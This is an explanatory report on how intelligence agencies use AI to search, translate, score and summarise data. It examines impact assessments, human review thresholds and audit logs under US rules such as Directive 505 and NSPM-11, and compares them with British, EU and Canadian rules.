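# Overseeing AI analysis tools in intelligence agencies: impact assessments, human review thresholds and audit logs

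## What intelligence AI tools do and who checks them

Intelligence agencies collect far more material than their staff can examine. They intercept calls and messages, take satellite images, receive tips from the public and buy commercial data such as phone location records. They increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to search, sort, translate, summarise and score this material before a person sees it. Much of it concerns individual people, and agencies keep most of what they do with it secret. Three safeguards apply to each AI tool: an assessment before the agency starts using it, a rule for when a person must review its output, and a log that others can audit afterwards.

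Agencies say they want the tools mainly because of the volume of data. William Adkins, the second in command at the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, said his agency was looking for "more needles in bigger haystacks" with too few people to do it, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*. Michele Bredenkamp (2026), director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery, told Congress that the data coming in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032. Agencies also face political pressure. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered them to buy AI faster, according to Collins's (2026) *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, is setting up a new centre for AI.

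### One analyst's day

In this invented example, an analyst at an agency like the NSA is tracing the people who buy machine parts for a foreign missile programme. Officials or public records describe a real counterpart to each tool in the example, though these are not all at one agency.

An analyst's day starts with a query, a search of stored data for a term such as a name, telephone number or email address. An older system returns exact matches, while an AI search can also return messages on a similar subject or activity that looks unusual. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's cybersecurity chief expects analysts to do "much faster" what now takes them days or weeks. If an AI search misses an important message, the people the agency was supposed to protect bear the consequences, and the analyst can't tell, because nothing on the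 screen shows that a message is missing. The search can also return the private messages of someone with no connection to the case. When the analyst reads them, that person loses some privacy without knowing it.

Half the results are in a language the analyst does not read, so a model translates them. The Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026) quotes an account in which Patel, the FBI director, put the accuracy of current models at 80% and said this lets linguists concentrate on the other 20%. It is unclear from the article whether the figure refers to words, sentences or whole documents. Linguists can concentrate on the other 20% only if they know which passages it includes. A fluent mistranslation looks just like a correct translation, so unless the model reliably marks its own doubtful passages, somebody has to check all of the output or a sample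 of it. When the model mistranslates slang or a joke as a threat, the speaker suffers the consequences.

Next the analyst wants to know whether the man in a photograph is the man on a visa application. Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn’t keeping up* reports that the FBI's face search takes a submitted photograph and returns a ranked list of candidates, and that FBI policy treats the results only as leads, which cannot by themselves justify an arrest. The list has a top candidate even if the right person is not in the database. This error harms people who look like the target or share his name, and in ordinary policing such misidentifications have contributed to wrongful arrests. MeriTalk reported that other FBI tools follow vehicles across places and times and link them to people, so someone who lends out a car may be linked to trips another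 person made.

When analysts have more leads than they can follow, a tool scores which ones need attention first. In the best-documented example, the FBI's tip line, software transcribes each call, drafts a summary, compares it with other open threats and assigns a "lead value" so that examiners see the most alarming calls first. Kash Patel said that people alone "would never sift through them all", and credited the system with stopping a school shooting in North Carolina. FedScoop's *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips* cites documents showing that the tip-scoring algorithms were running in 2019, so Patel was wrong to write that AI "had no role at the Bureau" when he arrived. A score that is too high may send agents to the home of someone harmless, while one that is too low leaves a real warning unread and people unprotected from what it warned of. Biometric Update points out that triage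 decides "what gets read at all", so an error there leaves little trace.

In the afternoon the analyst asks an AI tool to summarize forty intercepted conversations and then to write a first draft of a report. Defense Intelligence Agency staff have an in-house tool called ChatDIA, which the agency's chief AI officer discussed in War Room's *Modernizing the DIA with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the tools "won't do the thinking for our analysts" and, in the same sentence, that they will "help draft key judgments". Key judgments are the conclusions at the start of an assessment and often the only part a busy official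 reads, so his assurance is weaker than it sounds. Ellis expects that within a decade CIA officers will manage teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

Summaries go wrong mostly by omission, for example by leaving out the sentence in which the suspect turned down the deal. A draft report can also contain an invented claim, written as confidently as the rest. These errors harm both the official who relies on the report and the person the official then acts against. Errors from earlier in the day can also end up in the draft. Suppose a phrase mistranslated at ten o'clock raises a man's score at noon, and the score puts his conversations into the summary. The draft then presents the phrase, the score and the summary as three separate reasons for suspicion, although all three rest on the same mistranslation.

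### Why rare targets are hard

Some analysis tasks are harder for AI than others. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2023) describes a model that searched satellite images of about 35,000 square miles of south-eastern China for missile sites. It matched human analysts' 90% accuracy and worked eighty times faster. The same review found that commentators disagree about whether AI can predict events such as terrorist attacks and are generally pessimistic about predictions below the population level. Missile sites look alike and stay in one place, while people about to commit an attack are few and share little that distinguishes them from millions of harmless people.

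A false positive is a person or item the tool wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of all people or items examined that really are what the tool looks for. Precision is the share of flagged people or items that the tool flags correctly. When the base rate is very low, even a tool that is rarely wrong about any one person can have poor precision, because it examines so many harmless people that false positives can outnumber correct flags. An agency that reports 90% accuracy has therefore revealed little about how many of the people it flags are correct matches.

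### The three safeguards

Officials tend to answer such worries by saying that their staff check the output. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026 that what the models produce "will always require that human to double-, triple-check", ExecutiveGov reported. That leaves open who the human is, what they check the output against, and how anyone else could confirm that they checked it.

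An impact assessment (short for algorithmic impact assessment) is a structured written account of a tool's purpose, data, likely errors, effects on people and safeguards. The agency completes it before using the tool, to decide whether to use it at all. For a tip scorer, the agency would check how often urgent calls get low scores and whether the transcription copes with accents, while it is still easy to reject the tool. An agency can easily start using a tool before assessing it. In January 2026 the FBI disclosed nine AI uses that were already running and counted as "high-impact", the US government's label for uses with serious effects on people's rights or safety. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports that the bureau had not completed the required risk management for any of them. The bureau's chief AI officer, Katie Noyes, says an internal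 board reviews each use and handles its testing, which may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

A review threshold is a rule that sets when a person must review or approve a tool's output before anyone acts on it, and who that person must be. The trigger can be a score, a volume, a kind of person or a consequence. An agency might let software reorder a reading list unsupervised but require a named officer to listen to the original recording before anyone visits a caller's home. In setting the threshold, the agency also decides what nobody will review, such as tips that score too low.

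An audit log is a record, made by the system as it runs, of who did what, when, with which data and tool, and for what stated reason. Suppose an inspector asks, six months later, whether the analyst opened the forty conversations or only the summary. Memory is not reliable enough to settle this, and the analyst has an interest in the answer. The log can show what the analyst opened, but only if the designers made it record when files are opened.

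### Who does the checking

An overseer is a body that checks an agency's conduct. Overseers sit at very different distances from the tool.

An agency's compliance staff, lawyers and privacy officers are the overseers closest to its AI tools. They can question a tool's developers before launch, and GovCIO Media & Research reported that NSA employees give final approval that an AI system complies with the law. But working inside the agency does not guarantee that they can examine a tool fully. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Faiza Patel (2025) reviews a book by the law professor Ashley Deeks, who expects government lawyers to struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially when a contractor trained it. Patel adds that privacy and civil liberties offices have historically lacked the access and resources they need, and that the chief AI officers now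 at the major agencies have to both promote AI and police it.

An inspector general works within the government but independently of the programme's managers, and usually audits or investigates after the fact. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General, for example, examined whether the FBI and the intelligence arm of the Drug Enforcement Administration had met the AI requirements in a 2023 defence act. It found that both were at an early stage and that the FBI had a policy, an ethics council and an inventory. An audit of that sort establishes that the paperwork exists, but does not check the scores on a sample of a few hundred tips.

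Courts review what parties bring to them. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, approves individual surveillance orders. Under Section 702, which covered nearly 300,000 foreign targets in 2024, it periodically reviews the programme's rules but does not approve individual targets. Deeks thinks the court would demand to know a tool's training data and error rates when the government relies on it to seek an individual order. Faiza Patel is not convinced, and suggests that Congress require this disclosure. Ordinary courts must wait for someone to sue, and then defer heavily to the executive on national security, as Deeks said in a lecture that Handrinos (2026) summarised in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*.

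Independent commissions can read classified files without belonging to the agency. The American one, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, has reviewed facial recognition at airports, but it would need a far larger remit and budget to cover national security AI in general. Legislative committees can change the law and cut off money, but they depend on the executive for information and may not even know whether an important intelligence report came from an AI tool. The NGA has a partial remedy, a standard notice on its machine-made products stating that what the reader sees "has not been touched by human hands", according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. The notice would help a committee only if other agencies kept it when they used the product in their own reports.

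In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks counts whistleblowers among the traditional checks and would add some less obvious ones: foreign allies, states and localities, and US technology companies. Faiza Patel thought in 2025 that the companies were unlikely to restrain anyone. Early in 2026, Anthropic tried to do so by refusing to lift its restrictions on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense One reported that the government designated Anthropic's products a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to phase them out. Ellis said the CIA was looking to spread its business across several vendors.

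### What secrecy changes

When a civilian agency's software wrongly stops someone's benefits, the person notices the missing money and complains, appeals, finds a lawyer or calls a newspaper. If the fault is common, the complaints pile up until somebody investigates. This rarely happens with intelligence tools, because the people affected do not learn of the errors. Nobody tells a man that an analyst read his messages by mistake, or tells a traveller questioned at a border that a bad translation was the reason. Complaints will stay near zero whether the tool is good or bad, so overseers cannot use their absence to judge it. Deeks calls the wider problem a "double black box" because classification hides the decision from outsiders, and even the officials who use the model cannot easily see how it works.

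A British police case shows how much publicity it can take to expose a single error. In October 2025 West Midlands Police sent a written intelligence report to the local group that advises on the safety of public events, which was considering whether Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters could attend a football match in Birmingham. The report cited the club's previous match in Britain, against West Ham in November 2023, but no such match had taken place. According to *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), the chief constable told the police inspectorate, and later a parliamentary committee, that the force had not used AI for the report. Another interviewee told inspectors that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, a commercial AI assistant. The inspectorate also found that some of the report's contents had never passed through the force's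 own intelligence unit, where someone might have caught the mistake. The chief constable eventually conceded in a letter to MPs that the force had used AI, as Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reported.

The dates cast doubt on Computing's claim that the invented match was behind the decision to ban the fans. On 16 October the group advised against admitting them, and the report with the false match is from 24 October, though the group's chair intended to use it to reconsider the question. Cooke blames confirmation bias more than software, and lists seven other inaccuracies in the same report, none of which he attributes to AI.

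The exposure depended on conditions that would rarely apply to a classified report. Someone leaked the document, and the Dutch police were willing to talk when *The Sunday Times* called them about other passages in it. The fixture list was public. A minister commissioned an inspection, which gathered about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people, and a parliamentary committee asked questions in public. Even so, the inspectorate learned of Copilot's role from an interviewee, not from any log.

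The intelligence agencies disclose too little about their use of AI to make up for this. Joshua Rudd (2026), the NSA's director, told Congress in an unclassified statement that developing AI tools is "a constant, not an exception", but named none of them. The ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, could list only broad categories of NSA use, including language processing and monitoring the agency's own analysts. The FBI publishes more because its law enforcement work falls under civilian disclosure rules. Even so, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the FBI's entry for one tool describes the output only as "text". The bureau's public inventory from January 2026 lists 50 uses, while Noyes put the number of approved uses at 139 that August. Timing explains some of that gap, since the bureau says new approvals will appear in the next annual list.

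Legislation can reduce secrecy about intelligence work. Congress required the executive to review the surveillance court's most significant opinions for declassification, and the redacted versions released since have shown the public how certain programmes work and where agencies broke the rules. Faiza Patel takes this as evidence that the government could release more about its AI tools than officials commonly assume.

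## Which rules apply to a tool

Most US rules on AI in intelligence are instructions from one part of the executive branch to another, so a later president can withdraw them. In June 2026 President Trump withdrew the most detailed ones. A directive still requires agencies to assess their AI tools, but it relies on the withdrawn documents for the standards those assessments must meet.

Which rules cover a tool depends first on whether it is part of a national security system, meaning a government information system used for intelligence, military command or similar work. Such systems are exempt from many civilian technology rules. The FBI does both law enforcement and intelligence work, so it has to determine which of its tools are exempt. Surveillance law separately limits what data an agency may collect and search, whether a person or a model does the searching.

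### The 2024 memorandum and its Framework

The Biden White House issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had required it, as the law firm Covington explained in *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The working rules were in a companion document of the same date, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which covered AI in national security systems whether an agency had built or bought the tool.

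The Framework prohibited nine uses. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. They could not let AI make the final decision on an asylum claim, or send out intelligence analysis based only on AI output without warning the reader of this. The words "solely" and "unlawfully" narrow several of the bans a good deal. An agency with another reason to suspect a protester could argue that it was not tracking him solely for protesting.

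The category below prohibited uses was high-impact uses. A use was high-impact if the AI's output served as a principal basis for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks, including to privacy, civil liberties or safety. The Framework also listed uses that agencies had to presume were high-impact, such as classifying a person as a suspected terrorist or other national security threat where the label could affect that person's liberty, job or immigration status.

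These definitions give uneven results for the invented analyst tracing buyers of missile parts. A tool that labels particular buyers as members of a smuggling network would be presumptively high-impact if officials might act on the label. The translation model is not on the list, even though the label might come from a phrase it mistranslated. AI-written reports are on the list only where AI is the "sole means" of producing and disseminating finished analysis, so the presumption would not cover a draft that the analyst edited or the CIA's plan to have AI "help draft key judgments".

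For high-impact uses, agencies had to follow minimum practices. They had to assess risks and impact before use, test the tool in realistic conditions, train its operators and keep monitoring it. They also had to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, and ensure "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight".

An agency could use a tool without following one of these practices only if its chief AI officer personally granted a waiver, which lasted at most a year but could be renewed. The officer had to find in writing that compliance would increase the risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, or would unacceptably impede critical operations or gravely damage national security. The department head and the president's national security adviser had to be told of each waiver within three days. Once a year, the Director of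 National Intelligence (DNI), who coordinates the intelligence agencies, had to publish the total number of waivers, which would have given outsiders a rough idea of how often agencies bypassed the safeguards.

Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to begin following the minimum practices. Trump rescinded the practices a little over thirteen months later.

### Directive 505

*Artificial Intelligence* (2025), usually called Intelligence Community Directive 505, applies to all US intelligence agencies. Avril Haines, who led the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) under President Biden, signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration.

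The directive requires each agency to perform impact assessments on its AI "consistent with" NSM-25, the Framework and guidance from ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer. It was unclear from the start which tools this requirement covered. Read alone, it covers every AI tool an agency has, but the Framework required assessments only for high-impact uses and uses affecting federal staff, so an agency could assess only those and claim to be consistent with the Framework.

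Staff must be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" the AI's findings when appropriate, but they are not required to do so. They remain accountable for the analysis and decisions that follow. The directive sets no numerical threshold for review, and neither did the Framework. An agency could give each analyst several hundred scores an hour and still meet the requirement as written, provided the analyst could reject any of them.

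The directive's audit rules are firmer. An agency's AI must be auditable for performance and compliance with guidance, and the agency must audit it periodically. Agency staff must be able to review and verify the results. Agencies must also keep data traceable from a tool's inputs to its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". The directive does not specify how often audits must happen or what a log must record, and it gives no one outside the agency a right to repeat the audit.

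Three other duties help people find problems:

- Agencies must enter each model in a registry that covers the whole intelligence community. If one agency finds that a translation model fails on a dialect, others can check whether they use it too.
- Agencies must tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. The NGA's "human hands" notice is of this kind. Agencies may leave it out for operational or security reasons.
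- Agencies must report waivers to the intelligence community's chief AI officer within three days of issuing or renewing them. That officer then makes them available to ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer.

The directive's ordinary duties do not cover AI that is free to the public, provided an agency uses it lawfully, unmodified and on the same terms as the public. Only the community-wide risk management framework applies to such tools. An analyst who looked something up in a free chatbot, much as someone at West Midlands Police did with Copilot, could therefore be using a tool that no one had to register or audit. The exemption makes some sense for simple lookups such as train timetables, but it depends on the tool's price and terms of access, and free tools can put false claims into a report as easily as expensive ones. The directive also leaves out tools that an agency is only testing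 before a purchase, as long as it does not use them in operations.

### What NSPM-11 removed

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a new memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". It orders testing and makes agency heads responsible for keeping AI use within the law, but it does not require impact assessments, human review or audit logs.

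The memorandum does not define "associated guidance". The term must cover the Framework, which is NSM-25's companion. Directive 505 also looks like associated guidance, because its stated aims include advancing the goals of NSM-25, but it probably remains in force. Haines issued it under acts of Congress and a long-standing executive order on intelligence, not under NSM-25. Trump also told the agencies to update their existing policies, which suggests that he expected those policies to stay in force in the meantime.

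If so, the rescission affects some of its parts more than others. The audits, the registry, the notices to recipients and the power to reject AI findings don't depend on the rescinded documents. The impact assessments do, because the directive describes them mainly by referring to NSM-25 and the Framework. So do the restrictions on use and the minimum practices. Haines had told the community's chief AI officer to write a risk management framework that incorporated at least the 2024 practices. If the officer finished it before June 2026, agencies may have a text they can still follow, unless it too counts as associated guidance. Otherwise, they have a duty to assess their tools but little to show what counts as a sufficient assessment.

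Suppose an agency's lawyer has to approve a tool in July 2026 that scores how likely people are to be buying for a missile programme. Two months earlier, the lawyer could have found the tool on the list of high-impact uses and insisted on an assessment and a realistic test. The lawyer can still argue for both. When a US statute adopts a specific passage from another law, courts often treat the passage as copied into the statute, so repealing the original doesn't affect it. On that approach, the 2024 practices still apply through Directive 505. The tool's sponsor can reply that a directive is not a statute, that nobody can be bound to stay consistent with a policy the president has cancelled, and that Trump ordered agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". No court is likely to settle the matter, since the 2024 Framework and NSPM-11 both state that they create no rights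 anyone can enforce against the government.

The number of waivers has also become hard to interpret. An agency does not need a waiver from a practice that is no longer mandatory, so the number could fall to zero because the safeguards no longer apply. An overseer who sees a low number after June 2026 should ask which practices the agency still considers mandatory.

NSPM-11 was supposed to close this gap quickly. Trump gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the Office of Management and Budget 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems. The committee sets security policy for those systems across government, and the office does so for civilian ones. No public text of the policy had come to light by early December. The two bodies may have missed the deadline or issued the policy without publishing it, and a classified annex was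 due on the same date. The committee also had other work, because a week after NSPM-11 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which deals with the committee's structure and with cybersecurity.

The White House asked for the missing policy to match the civilian AI rules "to the extent appropriate". Those rules, set out in the budget office memorandum M-25-21, require impact assessments for high-impact AI. A policy that followed them closely would restore much of what NSPM-11 removed, but the White House's wording would also allow a policy that restored very little.

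Directive 505 has had one published amendment, a technical update to reflect orders, mainly on diversity programmes, that Trump signed on 20 January 2025. The amended text still cites NSM-25. It also cites Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump had revoked that same day, so the directive has cited a revoked order before. NSPM-11 requires agencies to update their policies after the new governance policy comes out, so any delay to that policy also delays the correction of the directive. Jay Clayton, the current DNI, is now responsible for the directive. He also leads a White House task force that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 5 October 2026).

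### What Congress requires

The duties that Congress has imposed are the most durable, because a president cannot rescind a statute by memorandum, but they are fairly limited. Section 3334m of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title requires the DNI to set policies on the AI that intelligence agencies build, buy and use, and to review or revise them every year. The policies must include minimum guidelines for evaluating how models perform. The section suggests doing this by specifying when to monitor, retrain or retire a model, how to audit it "as necessary", and what documents to give the auditor. It does not mention impact assessments or human review, so Clayton could drop both from Directive 505 and still comply with section 3334m.

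U.S. Congress (2025) added to these duties in the intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The head of each agency must now track and evaluate the performance of its AI, including its safety, fairness and lawfulness. The intelligence community's chief AI officer must set testing standards in proportion to risk, with benchmarks for common tasks such as machine translation and object recognition. For a tool like the analyst's translation model, these standards could matter more than the 2024 Framework because they apply beyond high-impact uses.

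The same act leaves less room for a loophole by requiring the DNI to apply the community's AI policies "to the greatest extent possible" to publicly available models hosted in classified environments. An agency that runs a commercial chatbot on its own secret network will therefore struggle to claim that it is exempt as public AI. The chatbot's website version can still be exempt if it is free.

Congress set no deadline for the testing standards and no reporting requirement for the performance evaluations, so legislators may have to ask whether the AI works. Its requirements on adoption are stricter. ODNI and five large agencies had 270 days to start measuring how well they adopt emerging technologies, and they must brief the intelligence and appropriations committees on the results within a year.

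Bills for fiscal year 2027 would give the committees more information. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) explains that the DNI would have to report any novel use of AI before an agency deploys it. The DNI would also have to issue guidance on AI agents, and the chief AI officer would review how agencies label AI-generated intelligence. Advance notice would help the committees, which often do not know which tools exist, but much depends on who decides that a use is "novel". The bill would also abolish the post of chief data officer for the intelligence community. Directive 505 makes that officer responsible for setting standards for documenting training data, so someone else would have to take over that work. The House intelligence committee approved its own version, which ExecutiveGov said combines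 more money for AI with expanded oversight. Neither bill was law in early December 2026.

### The case for speed and the case against

The administration argues that the 2024 rules slowed agencies down while rivals moved ahead. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls NSM-25 an outdated document that "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors. NSPM-11 adds that competitors use AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". On this view, accountability comes from the chain of command, which runs from the president through agency heads to the people using the tools, and needs less paperwork.

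These objections have some merit. Delay can cause harm, for instance when a warning goes unread because the tool that would have found it is awaiting approval. The Framework did ask chief AI officers to promote "equity and inclusion" in AI governance, which is presumably the sort of mandate the officials meant. But neither document names a tool that NSM-25 delayed. Under the Framework, an agency with an urgent need could have its own AI officer waive any minimum practice that unacceptably impeded critical operations. The Framework also did not require anyone to rely on a single vendor.

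*Speed Over Caution*, an article in the Small Wars Journal (2026), describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, is harsher. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. Comparing the 2024 prohibitions with those in NSPM-11 supports much of this criticism. In NSPM-11, Trump barred agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. The last was already illegal. NSPM-11 has no equivalent to the 2024 bans on inferring a person's emotions, or their religion from biometrics, which went further than a general instruction to obey the law.

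In March 2026, before NSPM-11, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the government's handling of classified information, published guidance on using AI with such material. The guidance, *Responsible Use of CNSI and CUI with AI*, says that agencies often adopt AI faster than anyone can write the guidance and risk policies for it. The administration could cite this as a reason to write shorter rules, but it is a weaker reason to cancel the old ones before the new ones are ready, as NSPM-11 did when it rescinded NSM-25 at once and allowed 90 days for a replacement.

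### How other systems treat national security

Other governments have written stricter AI rules for civilian agencies, but mostly left intelligence out of them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a company runs them, so a tool that a security service shares with ordinary police can still fall under the Act. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights does not require states to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international human rights law. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, first issued in 2019, made impact assessments compulsory for many federal decisions and tied human involvement to the level of impact, but it excludes national security systems.

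In the United Kingdom, Part 4 of the Data Protection Act 2018 is a separate regime for MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. Before one of these services starts a new type of processing, it must consider the effect on people's rights. It must also be able to establish the details of any automated processing afterwards. It may not take a decision that significantly affects someone solely by automated means, unless the law authorises this or another exception applies. The service can set that rule aside where national security requires, and a minister can certify that this is necessary. The British rules are less specific about AI than Directive 505, but they are in an act of Parliament, so a new government cannot cancel them with a memorandum.

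The table gives the position in early December 2026 for a tool that an agency uses only for intelligence.

| Rule | Impact assessment | Human review | Audit or log | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US statutes | Not required | Not required | Audit guidelines and performance tracking | Binding |
| Directive 505 | Required, but defined mainly by rescinded documents | Staff can reject findings; no threshold | Periodic audits by the agency itself | Probably still binding |
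| 2024 Framework | Required for high-impact uses | "Appropriate" oversight of high-impact uses | Monitoring and a yearly inventory | Rescinded June 2026 |
| NSPM-11 | Not required | Not required | Testing, but no log | Binding; governance policy not public |
| UK Data Protection Act, Part 4 | Duty to consider effects on rights | Limits on solely automated decisions, with a national security exemption | Processing must be traceable | Binding |
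| EU AI Act, Council of Europe convention, Canadian directive | Not required | Not required | Not required | National security excluded or optional |

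## Assessing a tool before it is used

An agency can carry out an impact assessment in roughly this order:

1. List every AI tool in use or on order, including AI features inside purchased software.
2. Screen the list for tools that need a full assessment.
3. State each tool's purpose and legal basis.
4. Describe the data it uses and the people it affects.
5. Test it under realistic conditions.
6. Record the expected error rates, the safeguards and the name of the person who accepts the remaining risk.
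7. Decide which changes to the model, the data or the use will require a new assessment.

The rescinded *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* contains the fullest American version of these steps, and an agency can still use it as a checklist. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence had already given agencies a list of questions in 2020, covering a tool's purpose and limits, its legal and privacy implications, when a person gets involved, and periodic review. *Artificial intelligence frameworks and regulation* (Horsley, 2024), by New Zealand's inspector-general of intelligence and security, summarises the list.

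The example in this section is an invented tool that uses travel records and intelligence reports to score and rank every traveller at a land border. Officers use the ranking to choose whom to question and search. Canada's border agency has a broadly similar real tool, the traveller compliance indicator. *Travellers to Canada face AI screening* (Moosapeta, 2025) reported that officers were using it at six land crossings, which the government would not name. *Border agency expands use of tool to identify ‘higher-risk travellers’* (CP24, 2025) reported that the agency built the tool in-house and plans to extend it to all land borders.

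### Finding the tools

Agencies often acquire AI inside software they bought for another reason. An update may add a summary button to a records system, for example, and nobody thinks of it as a new AI tool. The Framework dealt with this by covering any function that relied on AI, even if the rest of the system did not. An inventory built this way lists functions and what people use them for. Whoever compiles it needs purchasing records and suppliers' update notes, because a staff survey will miss features that staff don't recognise as AI.

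Canada published a register of federal AI systems in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) counted 409 systems in it, from 42 of the government's more than 200 departments and agencies. The register does not show whether the others have no AI or did not report it. According to the OECD's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, officials assembled the register from earlier assessments, information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. This method mainly finds tools that somebody has already described. Outside suppliers developed 38% of the listed systems, and about a quarter of the entries do not specify what data the system uses.

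Inventories can also include things they shouldn't. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found an entry that was not AI when it checked the Department of Homeland Security's list of AI uses in cybersecurity. Such a mistake does little harm in itself, but it gives an overseer reason to doubt that anyone checked the rest of the list. Yearly lists also go out of date quickly, as the FBI's did in 2026.

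### Deciding which tools need a full assessment

The Framework required agencies to compare every existing or planned use of AI with its definition of high-impact AI. The Canadian test is broader, covering any software that assists or replaces human judgement in a decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, even when an officer makes the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists launching an investigation as one such decision, and it counts a score, a summary or a fuzzy name match as assistance. A pilot also counts if its results affect real people.

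The two tests would give different results for a model that summarises a traveller's file for a border officer. Canada would require an assessment. In the United States, officials could have argued that the summary was not a "principal basis" for the decision because the officer also read other material. Canada's broader test produces more paperwork, some of it about harmless tools, but it also covers tools that could leave out the one fact in a traveller's favour.

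Screening can easily miss a tool that needs an assessment, because the people who do it often want to use the tool soon. The yearly inventory under the Framework covered only high-impact uses, so a tool wrongly classed as low-impact would have been missing from it too. An agency can reduce this risk by keeping one list of all its tools, with a sentence explaining why each excluded tool did not need an assessment. An overseer can then pick twenty exclusions at random and question them.

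### Purpose, law and proportionality

The agency has to state a specific purpose for the tool, such as "helping officers at land crossings choose which travellers to search for undeclared weapons", so that a reviewer would notice if someone began using the scores to find tax debtors. "Improving border security" is too broad because it would fit almost any tool. The agency also has to cite the law that lets it collect the data and use it in this way. Permission to collect travel records for customs checks may not extend to combining them with intelligence reports.

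The Framework required agencies to support the expected benefit with measurements or analysis and to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. For the traveller tool, the alternatives are officers' own judgement and random selection. If officers now find a weapon in one search out of fifty, but would find one in only one search out of sixty among the tool's top-ranked travellers, the agency has no case for using the tool to find weapons.

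Each factor in the score needs a justification too. The *Review of Air Passenger Targeting by the Canada Border Services Agency*, by Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, examined how the border agency selects air passengers for closer checks. It found that the border agency's use of passenger data complied with the Customs Act, but that the agency could not consistently justify the indicators it relied on. The border agency's records were also too poor for reviewers to verify whether it had followed the rules on passenger information, and this was a bigger problem with its manual method than with its automated one. Replacing human judgement with software can therefore make a decision easier to check, provided someone records why each indicator is used.

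Under British surveillance law, officials must also judge whether an intrusion is proportionate to what the agency hopes to gain. AI makes this harder. If software scans a million messages to pick out fifty for an analyst, a person reads few private messages, but the software has examined a great many people. In 2023 the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, studied how to judge such cases. The technology advisers to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees the agencies' use of surveillance powers, have produced an aid for officials making the judgement. The study and the aid both cover intrusion at several points, including the data that goes in, the results that come out and how much of either a person inspects. Under this approach, an official assessing the traveller tool would have to justify scoring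 everyone who crosses the border as well as searching the few who score highly.

### The data and the people in it

The Framework required agencies to document five things about a tool's data, as far as practicable:

- where it came from and how good it was
- how it related to the task
- whether it covered the range of inputs the tool would meet in real use
- whether the source was reliable
- how the agency would measure and limit errors

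An agency that could not see a supplier's training data had to obtain a sufficient description of it, which is easier to do before signing the contract. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* goes further. When a department licenses proprietary software, it must secure the government's right to test the software for an audit or investigation, and to let outside experts do so.

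Good documentation should disclose that past border records show whom officers suspected as well as who was smuggling, because officers find contraband only on people they search. A model trained on these records will learn to flag the same people. It will learn very little about smugglers whom officers always waved through, but it will look accurate when tested on the same records.

The description of affected people has to cover more than travellers, because the tool also processes data on people who may never come near the border, such as anyone named in an intelligence report about a traveller.

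### Testing

Under the Framework, agencies had to test AI in a "realistic context" and could not use it unless the tests confirmed that it worked and that the agency had sufficiently reduced the risks. For the traveller tool, realistic conditions include misspelled names, missing records and holiday traffic. The agency could run the tool for a few months without showing officers the scores, then compare its ranking with what officers found. It would also need to search some travellers at random during the trial to learn about people whom neither the officers nor the tool suspected.

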